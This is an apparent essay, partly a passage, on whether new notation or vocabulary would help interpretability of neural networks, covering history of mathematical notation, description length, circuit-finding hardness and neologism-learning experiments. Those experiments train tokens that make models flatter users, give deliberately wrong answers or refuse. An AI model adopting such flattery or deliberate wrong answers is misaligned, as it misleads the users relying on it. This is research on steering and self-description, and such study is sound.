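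The decline was real, at least in research. Craik says so, and Guicciardini (2024), in *Reconsidering the “decline of 18C British mathematics”*, points out that even the best recent histories mention very few British mathematicians from the later eighteenth century. The notation may have contributed, since the new subjects involved several variables at once, which the dots handle worst. But Continental mathematicians had no settled notation for this either. For decades they used an ordinary d, often in brackets, before the curly ∂ became standard. They started with the problems and adapted their notation to them, and British mathematicians could have adapted the dots if they had been working on the same problems.

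### What the Analytical Society changed

In 1812 Babbage, John Herschel, George Peacock and other Cambridge students founded the Analytical Society to promote Continental calculus and its d notation. Research at Cambridge was thriving within about twenty years, so the switch looks like a before-and-after test of the notation.

Craik's account makes Cambridge's change of notation a poor test of whether notation causes progress. The Society's 1813 volume of papers "had next to no effect", and the Society soon broke up. Its former members had far more influence with a translation of a French textbook by Lacroix in 1816 and a book of worked examples in 1820. In the 1820s Peacock and other young fellows reformed the Cambridge examinations. A high place in these could win a student a college fellowship, so private tutors began to coach ambitious students in the new methods. Students therefore got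 the d's at the same time as new mathematics, new books, new teachers and a strong reason to work hard.

Comparison with other places gives a little evidence about whether the notation caused the progress. Cambridge's Robert Woodhouse had promoted Continental methods for years before the Society existed. William Wallace's 1815 article in the *Edinburgh Encyclopaedia* was the first complete account in English of calculus in Continental notation, and Wallace later became professor in Edinburgh. Yet research revived in Cambridge and Dublin before it did in Scotland, where few students took advanced mathematics and the universities had no fellowships to keep good graduates. Dublin students went straight from no calculus to Continental calculus in about 1812, so the revival there cannot have come from giving up dot notation.

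The campaign does show that a university can change its notation quickly when its examinations reward the change. It also opened at least one line of work to which the d was well suited. French mathematicians had begun to calculate with d as if it were a quantity, a natural step for anyone who had noticed the pattern in dⁿ(uv). This calculus of operators became an early speciality at Cambridge, though the French had largely lost interest in it by then.

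### Why successes are weak evidence

Woodhouse preferred Leibniz's notation but objected to how the translators of 1816 argued for it. They compared fluxions as Newton first presented them with a differential calculus that others had spent more than a century improving. Most stories about notation have the same problem. Theorems, textbooks and trained users accumulate around a successful notation, and people later credit the notation for all of them. Feynman diagrams, for example, came with Dyson's proofs and a network of postdocs, and they spread mainly through personal teaching.

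Studying only successful notations can also exaggerate their role in progress. Suppose scientists introduced a thousand notations and great progress followed twenty of them. A historian who looked only at those twenty would find a new notation before every advance, even though only two per cent of all the notations came before one. To judge whether notations cause progress, one would also need to count the notations that led nowhere and the advances that needed none, such as Darwin's theory of natural selection. Nobody has made such a count. A few failures can at least suggest what the successes had that other notations lacked.

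Leibniz attempted one of the most ambitious notations, a universal characteristic in which people could settle any question by calculation. In drafts from 1679 he assigned numbers to concepts and multiplied them to form new ones. If animal is 2 and rational is 3, then human, meaning rational animal, is 6. "All humans are animals" is true because 2 divides 6. The arithmetic works, but the scheme failed because it required a list of the simple concepts from which all others are built, and no one could supply one. Leibniz brought the same faith in symbols to calculus, where his notation was a great success. There he had a much better starting point, because mathematicians had been finding tangents and areas for decades and knew what a correct answer looked like.

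Gottlob Frege's logical script of 1879 failed in a different way. Frege worked out how to express statements that combine "all" and "some", which earlier logic handled badly. In modern notation, the statement that every number has a larger one is

∀x ∃y (y > x)

Swapping ∀x and ∃y gives ∃y ∀x (y > x), which means that some number is larger than every number, and is false. Frege's notation could express this difference, but it used branching diagrams that spread down the page as well as across it. Almost nobody else adopted his notation. Whitehead and Russell based the symbols in *Principia Mathematica* (1910) on Giuseppe Peano's, which run along a line, but acknowledged Frege as their main source for the logic.

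Logicians discarded the layout of Frege's notation but kept variables, signs that govern them, and exact rules for moving from one formula to the next. These are as much a part of a notation as the shapes of its marks, so notation may still have made a difference to logic. Frege's case suggests that a field may need a notation with a certain structure without needing one particular notation.

Quaternions had devoted supporters and still lost. William Rowan Hamilton introduced them in 1843 as numbers of the form a + bi + cj + dk, with i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1. The last three terms can represent a direction in space, and multiplying two directions gives, for example,

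(i + 2j)(3i + j) = −5 − 5k

A physicist needs only the first part of the product, with its sign reversed, to calculate the work done by a force, and only the second part to calculate the force's turning effect. In the 1880s Josiah Willard Gibbs and Oliver Heaviside separated these into two products, which students now learn as the dot product, here 5, and the cross product, here −5k. Peter Guthrie Tait, Hamilton's leading follower, fought the change bitterly, but by about 1910 most physicists had switched to vectors. The rules of quaternions are valid, and they allow division by any quaternion except zero, which vectors have no equivalent for. Physicists gave quaternions up because multiplying them combines two quantities that physicists usually wanted separately. Programmers now use quaternions to calculate rotations, where they need the full product.

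### Notations that came before the theory and after it

Newton's dot notation could not have helped him discover calculus, because he introduced it in the early 1690s, about twenty-five years after he had worked out the method. In 1713 Johann Bernoulli noticed that there were no dots in Newton's early letters or in the *Principia* of 1687, and argued that Newton must have discovered calculus after Leibniz published it in 1684. Bernoulli was wrong because he assumed that a method and its notation arrive together. Leibniz, by contrast, began using d and the integral sign ∫ in his notes of 1675, while he was still finding the rules, so his notation may well have helped him.

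Vectors also came after the theory they are famous for expressing. James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electricity and magnetism in 1865 as twenty equations, mostly written out one component at a time. About twenty years later, Heaviside condensed its core into four vector equations. That made the theory much easier to learn and use, but Maxwell had already predicted electromagnetic waves without vectors. Physicists could likewise see that the Parke–Taylor formula for gluons was simple before they rewrote it with spinor products.

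Feynman diagrams remain the best case for the historical argument, because Dyson's general proof about the infinities came after them and depends on them. Chemical formulas are another good case if Klein is right that chemists used them to bring order to organic chemistry. These cases give some support to the argument's first premise, that some sciences had the facts or equations but made little progress until someone introduced a new notation, though calculus is a poor example of it. The second premise, that the notation caused a good part of the progress, is much harder to establish, because in every well-documented case the notation came with new ideas or good teachers, and usually both.

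History therefore makes it plausible that a new notation would help people understand neural networks, but it gives only weak grounds for expecting a large effect. It gives no grounds for thinking that understanding requires a new notation, since the British did excellent mathematics with Newton's dots and Schwinger removed infinities without Feynman diagrams. The difference between Leibniz's two projects is a more useful guide. His calculus notation represented quantities that mathematicians could already work with, while his universal characteristic depended on a list of basic concepts that nobody had.

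## How does a notation help, and what can it not do?

A telephone directory sorted by name and one sorted by number contain the same entries, but finding a friend's number takes seconds in the first and could take days in the second. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) calls two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could construct each from the information in the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, every conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. The two directories are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent. *Informational equivalence but computational differences* (Waszek, 2022) traces this distinction to a dispute among psychologists in the 1970s about whether people have image-like mental representations.

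Anyone with a copy of a neural network already has all its weights, so a notation can't add information about what the network computes. It can only reduce the work of drawing conclusions from the weights.

### The pulley problem

Larkin and Simon measured this work on a textbook problem with two weights, three pulleys and several ropes, all in balance. The task is to find the ratio of the second weight to the first. They wrote the problem as a list of short statements, such as "weight W1 hangs from rope Rp", and added four rules of statics, including the rule that a rope has the same tension on both sides of a frictionless pulley. If the first weight is 1, applying the rules six times gives tensions of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4 in successive pieces of rope. Ropes with tensions 1 and 4 hold up the second weight, so it is 5 times as heavy as the first.

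The logic is simple, but a reader has to keep finding the right statements. Larkin and Simon modelled a reader who goes through the list in order and must check all of it whenever a rule requires that no other rope supports a weight. This reader looks at 138 items, 31 of them for the last step. Larkin and Simon then indexed the same facts by position, as a drawing does. The reader now has at most two neighbouring places to look at each step, and the few wrong attempts fail immediately. Both versions use the same rules of physics and the same seven steps, so the drawing helps mostly by reducing search. It also spares the reader from keeping track of labels such as W1 and Rp.

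The figure of 138 comes from a model and depends on the assumption that the reader has no index to the list. Larkin and Simon did observe that everyone they gave the problem to drew a sketch.

A diagram saves work only for someone who knows how to use it. Physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon suggest that many of them have never learned rules for making inferences from one. They also warn that every diagram makes some inferences easy, but "nothing ensures that these inferences must be useful". For example, the usual drawing of a transformer makes it easy to see which layer feeds into which, but interpretability researchers already know that.

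### Multiplying with Roman numerals

The best-known claim for notation comes from a 1911 book for general readers by Alfred North Whitehead, Russell's co-author on *Principia Mathematica*. He wrote that a good notation relieves the brain of unnecessary work and so frees it for more advanced problems. His main example was Arabic numerals. He thought even multiplication was difficult before they were introduced.

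To multiply 23 by 15 in Roman numerals, multiply each symbol of XXIII by X and then by V:

XXIII × X = CCXXX

XXIII × V = LLVVV

Combining and sorting the results gives CCLLXXXVVV. Replacing LL with C and VV with X gives CCCXXXXV, usually written CCCXLV, which is 345.

To multiply 23 by 15 in Arabic numerals, you start with 5 × 3, which is 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then 5 × 2 is 10, and the carried 1 makes it 11, so the first row is 115. The second row is 23 moved one place to the left, or 230, and the two rows add up to 345.

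The Roman method took ten products of single symbols and the Arabic method took four, but the Roman products are much easier. Multiplying by X turns I into X and X into C, and multiplying by V turns I into V and X into L. Someone who uses Arabic numerals has to memorise 36 products, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and keep track of what to carry. The Roman method takes far too many products when the numerals are long. The number 888 is DCCCLXXXVIII, which has twelve symbols, so squaring it takes 144 products instead of the nine needed with Arabic numerals.

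Schlimm and Hansjörg Neth built computer models of both methods in 2008 and found the same trade-off. Calculating with Roman numerals required less memory but many more steps on paper. Lengnink and Schlimm (2010), in *Learning and understanding numeral systems*, conclude from this work that the Roman system "has no limitations in principle" for basic arithmetic. Whitehead was right that Arabic numerals save work on large multiplications, but he exaggerated how hard it was to calculate with Roman numerals.

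Zhang and Norman (1995), in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, explain such differences by asking which information needed for a task is on the page and which the reader has to remember. The position of an Arabic digit shows its power of ten, for instance, but the reader has to remember that the shape 7 means seven. With Roman numerals, a person can add XXIII and XV to get XXXVIII by combining the symbols and putting them in order, without knowing that 3 + 5 = 8. So it makes little sense to rank two notations without naming a task.

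Kenneth Iverson, who designed the programming language APL, applied Whitehead's claim to programming in his 1979 Turing Award lecture, *Notation as a Tool of Thought*. In APL, ⍳5 is the list of whole numbers from 1 to 5, and a slash inserts the operation on its left between the items of the list on its right. So +/⍳5 is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5, or 15. A reader who understands this can guess that ×/⍳5 is 120, and may go on to try other operations. Iverson called such a notation suggestive. He also wanted notations to hide detail and to make formal proofs easy. Neither he nor Whitehead measured how much thought a notation saves.

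### How much shorter can a description get?

Shorter descriptions are one obvious way to save work, and mathematicians have proved limits on them. The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a given language. Call a language universal if it can express every computation, as Python can, and let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that prints x. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

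|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

To prove this, we put an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of the shortest program for x in B. The result is a program in A that prints x, and it is longer than the original only by the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The theorem still allows descriptions short enough for people to read to be much shorter in one language than in another, because c can be large. Suppose c is 100,000 bits. That is negligible compared with the weights of a language model, which take up trillions of bits. But a person might want to read a 2,000-bit explanation of a single attention head, and c is fifty times as long as that.

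The constant also roughly measures how much a reader would have to learn to use the new language. Someone who learns it once can then save up to c bits on each of a thousand explanations. But if we treat the thousand explanations as one long text, the theorem limits the total saving to c bits. Users of the old language could get almost all of the benefit by defining the new vocabulary once, in a list at the start.

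A second result limits every notation, including those that nobody has invented yet. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten a string by more than k bits, a notation must give it a description of at most n − k − 1 bits, and the number of such descriptions is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1

Each description can stand for only one string, so a notation can shorten fewer than one in 2ᵏ strings of a given length by more than k bits. With k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. A notation therefore cannot shorten most things by much, and it is useful only if the things people care about are among the few that it can.

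Trained networks could well have short descriptions, because training does not set weights at random. Some even have one that is exact and very short. Suppose a small network learned to add from examples that one line of code can generate. If the run is reproducible, the training program, that line and the random seed determine every weight, and all three might fit on two pages. But nobody could learn from those pages how the network adds, so a short description is not always an explanation.

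It is also much easier to confirm that a short description exists than to rule one out, because finding one is enough to confirm it. Chaitin proved that, beyond a certain length that depends on the axioms, no consistent system of axioms can prove that a particular string lacks a shorter description. The argument from history depends on the assumption that what networks compute has enough structure for a brief and correct notation. Researchers can support this assumption by finding such descriptions, but repeated failure to find them would not prove that none exist.

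### Definitions and lemmas

Definitions can produce enormous savings when something repeats. Let f be any function whose outputs can serve as its inputs, and write

f₁(x) = f(f(x))

f₂(x) = f₁(f₁(x))

and so on, until

f₂₀(x) = f₁₉(f₁₉(x))

Each line doubles the number of times that f acts on x, so f₂₀ applies it 2²⁰ (1,048,576) times. Twenty short lines replace an expression with more than a million f's.

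The definitions don't make f₂₀ any faster to compute, because a computer that follows them still applies f more than a million times. Avoiding that requires knowing something about f. Suppose f adds 2. Then f₁ adds 4 because it adds 2 twice, f₂ adds 8 because it adds 4 twice, and twenty such steps show that f₂₀ adds 2,097,152. Each step is a lemma, a small result that the next step uses without proving it again.

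Logicians know how much lemmas can save. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that they are never strictly necessary in ordinary predicate logic, since there is a procedure for turning any proof that uses lemmas into one that doesn't. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that the price can be absurd. They constructed series of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas, but whose proofs without lemmas grow at least as fast as a tower of powers of two:

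2, 2² = 4, 2⁴ = 16, 2¹⁶ = 65,536, 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, …

The fifth number already has 19,729 digits. Both kinds of proof establish the same theorems from the same axioms, but only one kind is short enough to write down.

Experts seem to save work in a similar way. Larkin and Simon point out that the rule about tension on both sides of a pulley follows from Newton's laws, and that an experienced solver applies it directly instead of deriving it each time. They think much of what people call intuition consists of such stored results. For neural networks, the equivalent would be a proven result about a common arrangement of weights, which researchers could apply wherever they found that arrangement. Naming the arrangement would make the result easier to state, but somebody would still have to discover the result.

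Definitions have a cost too, since people have to write them down and learn them. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, is a way of deciding when they are worth it. Choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D for someone who already knows H. Suppose a coin lands heads 100 times in 1,000 tosses. Listing the results one by one takes 1,000 bits. Stating the number of heads takes 10 bits, and picking out the actual sequence from all those with 100 heads takes about 464 more, so the total is only 474. A hypothesis that fits the data badly gains nothing from being short, because the corrections make the second term long.

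Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied the principle to sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). If the only aim were to describe each activation vector with as few features as possible, the best dictionary would have one feature for every example, and each description would be a single, uninformative feature. Description length penalises such a dictionary because picking one feature out of 30 million takes about 25 bits, compared with 10 bits for one out of 1,000, and the dictionary itself also has to be written down. On images of handwritten digits, the dictionary with the shortest total description had features for substantial pieces of pen stroke, rather than for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

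That is an encouraging result on a very simple data set. But L(H) depends on the language used to state the hypothesis, and hypotheses that people can read are short enough for the constant in the invariance theorem to matter. Two researchers with different vocabularies could apply the principle correctly and still prefer different explanations of the same network.

### Why finding a circuit is hard in any notation

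Even if a short description exists, somebody has to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard this is for circuits, the parts of a network said to produce a particular behaviour. They use multi-layer perceptrons, with each neuron as a unit. One problem they study is to find, for a given network, input and number u, a set of at most u neurons that still produces the network's original output on that input after the rest of the network is removed. Trying every set is infeasible, since a network with 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ possible sets.

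Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed circuit by running it, but a fast method that always finds one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that no one knows how to solve quickly, such as many kinds of scheduling. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem is probably harder still, and even checking an answer may take too long. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look right on test data but fail on other inputs.

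Attempts to make the problem easier have mostly failed. It remains hard when the network is shallow, when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size, or when the answer only has to be right with high probability or in all but a few cases.

It is easy to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, which is a weaker requirement than every neuron mattering. The search removes neurons from the full network one at a time. Because the full network gives the right output and an empty one does not, some removal must break the behaviour, and the neurons left just before that removal form the circuit. This takes at most one test per neuron, but the circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues observe that a popular automated method for finding circuits works in much the same way, and they expect its results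 to have the same flaw.

A better notation can't make the hard version easy unless translating into or out of it is slow, or P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve. If a computer could quickly translate any network into the notation, solve the problem there, and translate the answer back, it would have a fast method for the original problem, which is NP-complete and so has no such method unless P = NP. Writing whole numbers as products of primes is an example of a notation with slow translation. It makes it easy to see that 2 · 7 · 13 divides 2 · 3 · 7 · 13, but nobody has published a fast way to get large numbers into this form on an ordinary computer.

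Researchers can still make the search easier by changing the question. They could look for circuits made of larger parts, which leaves fewer combinations to try, though they would first have to find the right parts. A new notation may well help them think of such a change, but the notation alone would not make the search easier.

These hardness results rest on several assumptions. One is that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved, though most researchers believe it (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). The conclusion about shallow networks also needs a stronger unproved assumption, that certain problems stay hard even when some of their parameters are small. One of the main reasons to believe this was the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI announced a proof against in October 2026. That proof doesn't show that the stronger assumption is false, and it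 makes no practical difference to anyone looking for circuits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the worst case matters. NP-completeness describes how hard a problem's hardest instances are, and trained networks may not be among them. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle large instances of one NP-complete problem, and Adolfi and colleagues show that some versions of circuit-finding can be translated for these solvers. They consider it possible that real networks have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. Their results apply only partly to transformers, because transformers have attention heads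 as well as multi-layer perceptrons. The results are also about finding circuits, so they don't limit how much a notation could help someone understand a circuit that has already been found.

### Five tests for a notation

These results suggest five questions to put to any notation that people propose for neural networks.

1. **Does it have fixed meaning?** Two people who read the same expression should arrive at the same computation. Otherwise nobody can check whether the expression is equivalent to the network, or how far it departs from it.
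2. **Does it have valid rules of manipulation?** The solver of the pulley problem saved work by applying rules directly, without going back to Newton's laws. Such rules are safe only if they never lead from a true description to a false one.
3. **Does it give shorter or easier descriptions?** A fair count includes the definitions and the corrections for whatever the description gets wrong. A notation can also pass by reducing search, as the pulley diagram did, even if it takes up as much space as the text it replaces.
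4. **Has it led to results that people had not obtained before?** A notation can make many conclusions easy without making any useful ones easy, and restating known results in it doesn't settle which kind it is.
5. **Do people other than its inventors use it?** The inventors already know the notation, so only newcomers have to decide whether it is worth the effort of learning.

Some valuable notations have failed at least one of the five tests. Feynman's diagrams had no agreed rules in 1948, and almost no one used Frege's script. The fifth test is the least reliable for a young notation, because adoption depends heavily on who teaches it. The fourth is the hardest to pass and matters most. But a new result is good evidence for a notation only if people had tried and failed to get it by other means, as physicists had with the infinities that Dyson dealt with.

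## Do researchers lack words for what they find inside networks?

Interpretability researchers use the basic terms "feature", "circuit" and "mechanistic" in several senses each. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that people in mechanistic interpretability do "not yet share a formal definition" of a mechanistic description. They also list a formal definition of features among the open problems they hope a theory of learning will solve in the next decade. Loose terms could mean that the field lacks a language, but they are also normal in a young field, so it matters what the disagreements are about.

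### Three disputed words

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of "mechanistic". In the narrowest, research is mechanistic only if it finds which internal values cause which others on the way from input to output. A looser technical use covers any description of a network's internals. People also use the word for any work from one particular research community, or for interpretability research in general.

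Suppose someone finds that a simple classifier can predict the grammar of a sentence from a model's activations. This finding is mechanistic in the looser technical sense, but not in the narrowest sense, because it only shows a correlation. If "mechanistic" refers to a research community, whether the finding counts depends on who did the work.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. Around 2021, researchers from this tradition turned to language models, whose internals another community had been studying for about five years, often with similar methods. The term, which had marked a real difference in method, then came to mark a difference in culture. One popular guide classed a technique as mechanistic but did not class the paper it credited with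 the technique that way. As mechanistic interpretability attracted money and students, researchers from the older community began to use the label too. Barez and colleagues now count work from the 1980s as part of the field's history.

Stricter definitions haven't settled the matter. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, ask only that researchers translate a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms". Others want a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude induction heads, one of the field's best-known findings. These attention heads help a model continue ABABA with B by finding an earlier A and attending to what came after it,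 but this account doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

Researchers disagree about what a "circuit" has to do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines circuits as "subgraphs of a neural network that implement specific algorithmic functions". Saphra and Wiegreffe define a circuit as a group of components that "closely (or faithfully) replicate the full model's performance" on a narrow task. A group of components could meet the second definition but not the first if it produced the right outputs in a different way from the full network.

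"Feature" causes more trouble. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that the word sometimes means a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. It borrows the term "vehicle" for the first and "content" for the second. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use both senses in a single paragraph, where features are first properties "encoded in neurons", then a detector that responds to curves, and then directions in activation space. As a result, a claim like "the model has a feature for sarcasm" could mean that some direction responds to sarcastic text, or that sarcasm affects the model's answers. The first could be true and the second false if later layers don't use that direction.

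Even people who always mean the vehicle disagree about what it is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the candidates, and attributes the ambiguity to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis".

These disputes have different causes, and a new language would resolve few of them. "Mechanistic" is ambiguous because two communities merged without agreeing on terms. Two old terms from philosophy, "vehicle" and "content", are enough to distinguish a feature's form in the network from what it represents. The dispute over neurons and directions is about what networks contain, so choosing a definition can't settle it. The confusion is therefore better evidence that the field lacks a theory than that it lacks words. Cantor's early work on sets shows that such confusion need not stop progress.

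### The case for new words

A more serious complaint is that networks may use concepts that no human language has a word for. Researchers mostly use plain English to name what they find. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes how Anthropic automates this for sparse autoencoders. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. The model then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to other passages, and the correlation between predicted and actual responses is the feature's interpretability score. A low score could mean that English has no word for what the feature responds to, but it could also mean that the description is poor or that the feature responds to nothing coherent.

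Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should stop relying on existing words. Their premise is that humans and machines divide up the world differently. For example, when the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, it may have recognised a pattern that no human player had a concept for. They also cite a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles. If machines have such concepts, people need a way to refer to them, just as chess players need words like "fork" and "pin" to discuss a game without describing every position in full.

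A good word also has to be at a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific, and "thing" is too general. Hewitt and colleagues compare a full mechanistic description of a network to the first and testing only its outputs to the second, and they want words in between. They also hope new words will reduce wishful thinking. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". An invented name would have reminded them that the network's concept probably differs from the human one.

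The paper answers four opposing views, some more convincingly than others.

Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts. They reply that a meaningless change to a prompt can still alter a model's answer drastically, and that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between models' concepts and ours. The first point is a fair objection to the claim that the gap must close. The second is weaker, because a system can outperform people without having any concept that they lack. A pocket calculator does this, and a chess program could win by looking further ahead with an ordinary human idea of a good position. Simon and colleagues review evidence that different networks' internal representations become more alike as models improve, but similarity between networks is little evidence of similarity to people.

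**Existing words are enough, because a longer description can always replace a new word.** Hewitt and colleagues concede that English may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps at length, but they argue that long descriptions stifle communication. It would be hard to talk about houses, for example, if we had to describe one every time we mentioned it and had no way to form "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words would help, but it doesn't support the claim in their paper's title that people can't understand AI without new words.

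One alternative to new words is a complete map of a model's features and circuits. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this approach can scale to large models. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't understand the worm. The comparison is loose, because the proposed map would also record what each part does. The point about scale is stronger, but it applies to new words too, since nobody could learn one for each of the more than 30 million features that Anthropic found in a single model.

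No level of detail is obviously the right one for explaining a network, since below its units there is code, then silicon, then atoms. This is a convincing reply to the view that the best explanation is an exact one with as little abstraction as possible. But it doesn't favour words over other kinds of abstraction, and mechanistic researchers already use another kind when they group neurons into circuits.

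### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues also propose a way to make such words. They add a new token to the vocabulary and put it into ordinary English prompts. They train its embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, on examples of the answers they want. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

One of the first new words researchers created was meant to make a model's answers more varied. They asked Google's model Gemma to guess a secret whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance (1 − (8/9)¹⁰) of finding the number within ten tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even with a hundred tries its chance was only about 20%, close to the 2/9 chance that the number is 5 or 7. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of finding the number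 rose sharply.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B, a small model with about four billion weights. They chose seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or giving wrong answers, and had a stronger model write examples of each. Every training prompt ended with a request of the form "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. They then measured how much of the distance between Gemma's usual behaviour and the examples the word covered on 100 new questions:

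score = (result − usual behaviour) / (examples − usual behaviour)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words, and the examples of short answers averaged 90. The new word for short answers scored 105%, meaning it cut the average to about 55 words, slightly past the 90-word target.

They also asked Gemma what each new word meant, and tested its replies by putting them into the prompt in place of the word. Each reply was either a single synonym or a long description.

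| Behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

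The new words clearly control the model. Each one, except the word for long answers, covers nearly all of the distance or slightly more, even though training changed only one vector.

But all seven behaviours already have English names, and the stronger model wrote its examples from English instructions, so the obvious comparison is with a plain English instruction. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) made this comparison on another small model, Mistral 7B, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. For short answers, the new word scored 95.5% and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word scored 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains new embeddings only from English definitions of a concept, so it can't show that English was inadequate, though it may be a handy way to store a definition.

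### The "lack" answer

The best-known result came from an informal experiment with a new word for single-sentence answers. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word, and the list included "lack". They thought this was a mistake, but tried asking Gemma for "a lack answer" anyway. The average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a lack answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The same wording also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never been given the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

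Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models the same way the new word does, although people see no connection between the two. Hewitt adds in a blog post, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" describes the new word better than the English phrase does.

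The example is striking but gives only weak support to the idea that machines have a vocabulary of their own. A person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out. Both models come from Google, so their agreement may reflect similar training. On the table's scale, the drop from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 covers about 65% of the distance to the single-sentence examples, while the best synonym in the later test, "statement", makes sense to people and covered 86%.

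### Does the model know what the word means?

Some of Gemma's long descriptions are impressive. After seeing only examples of wrong answers, with no explanation, it wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". If models could reliably describe what they have learned from data, interpretability researchers would have a powerful tool, whether or not they needed new words.

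The average of 83% exaggerates how well Gemma does this. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into the description that was tested. Gemini also received Gemma's answers to similar questions without the word, so its description could have included changes in behaviour that Gemma never described. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word for frequent use of "like". An inaccurate description can also score highly. The description of the word for wrong answers scored 127% because it went too far, with instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters.

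Gemma's synonyms for the new words seem to reflect the words that training started from, not what training added. Each new embedding began as a copy of an existing word's embedding, which training then adjusted. The word for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Asking for an "accurate" answer, without the new word, covers 27% of the distance to short answers, slightly more than the average first synonym does. The starting word helps explain the other synonyms, but not "lack".

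Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found the same thing in a newer and larger model. They wanted to tie unwanted behaviour, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, to a word that users can't type. Their starting word was "thing". When they asked OLMo what the trained word meant, its most common answers were "entity" and "object". Gemma 4 most often answered "understand" or "lied". Qwen came closest, with a few answers like "risky" and "careless", but its most common answer was "imbalance".

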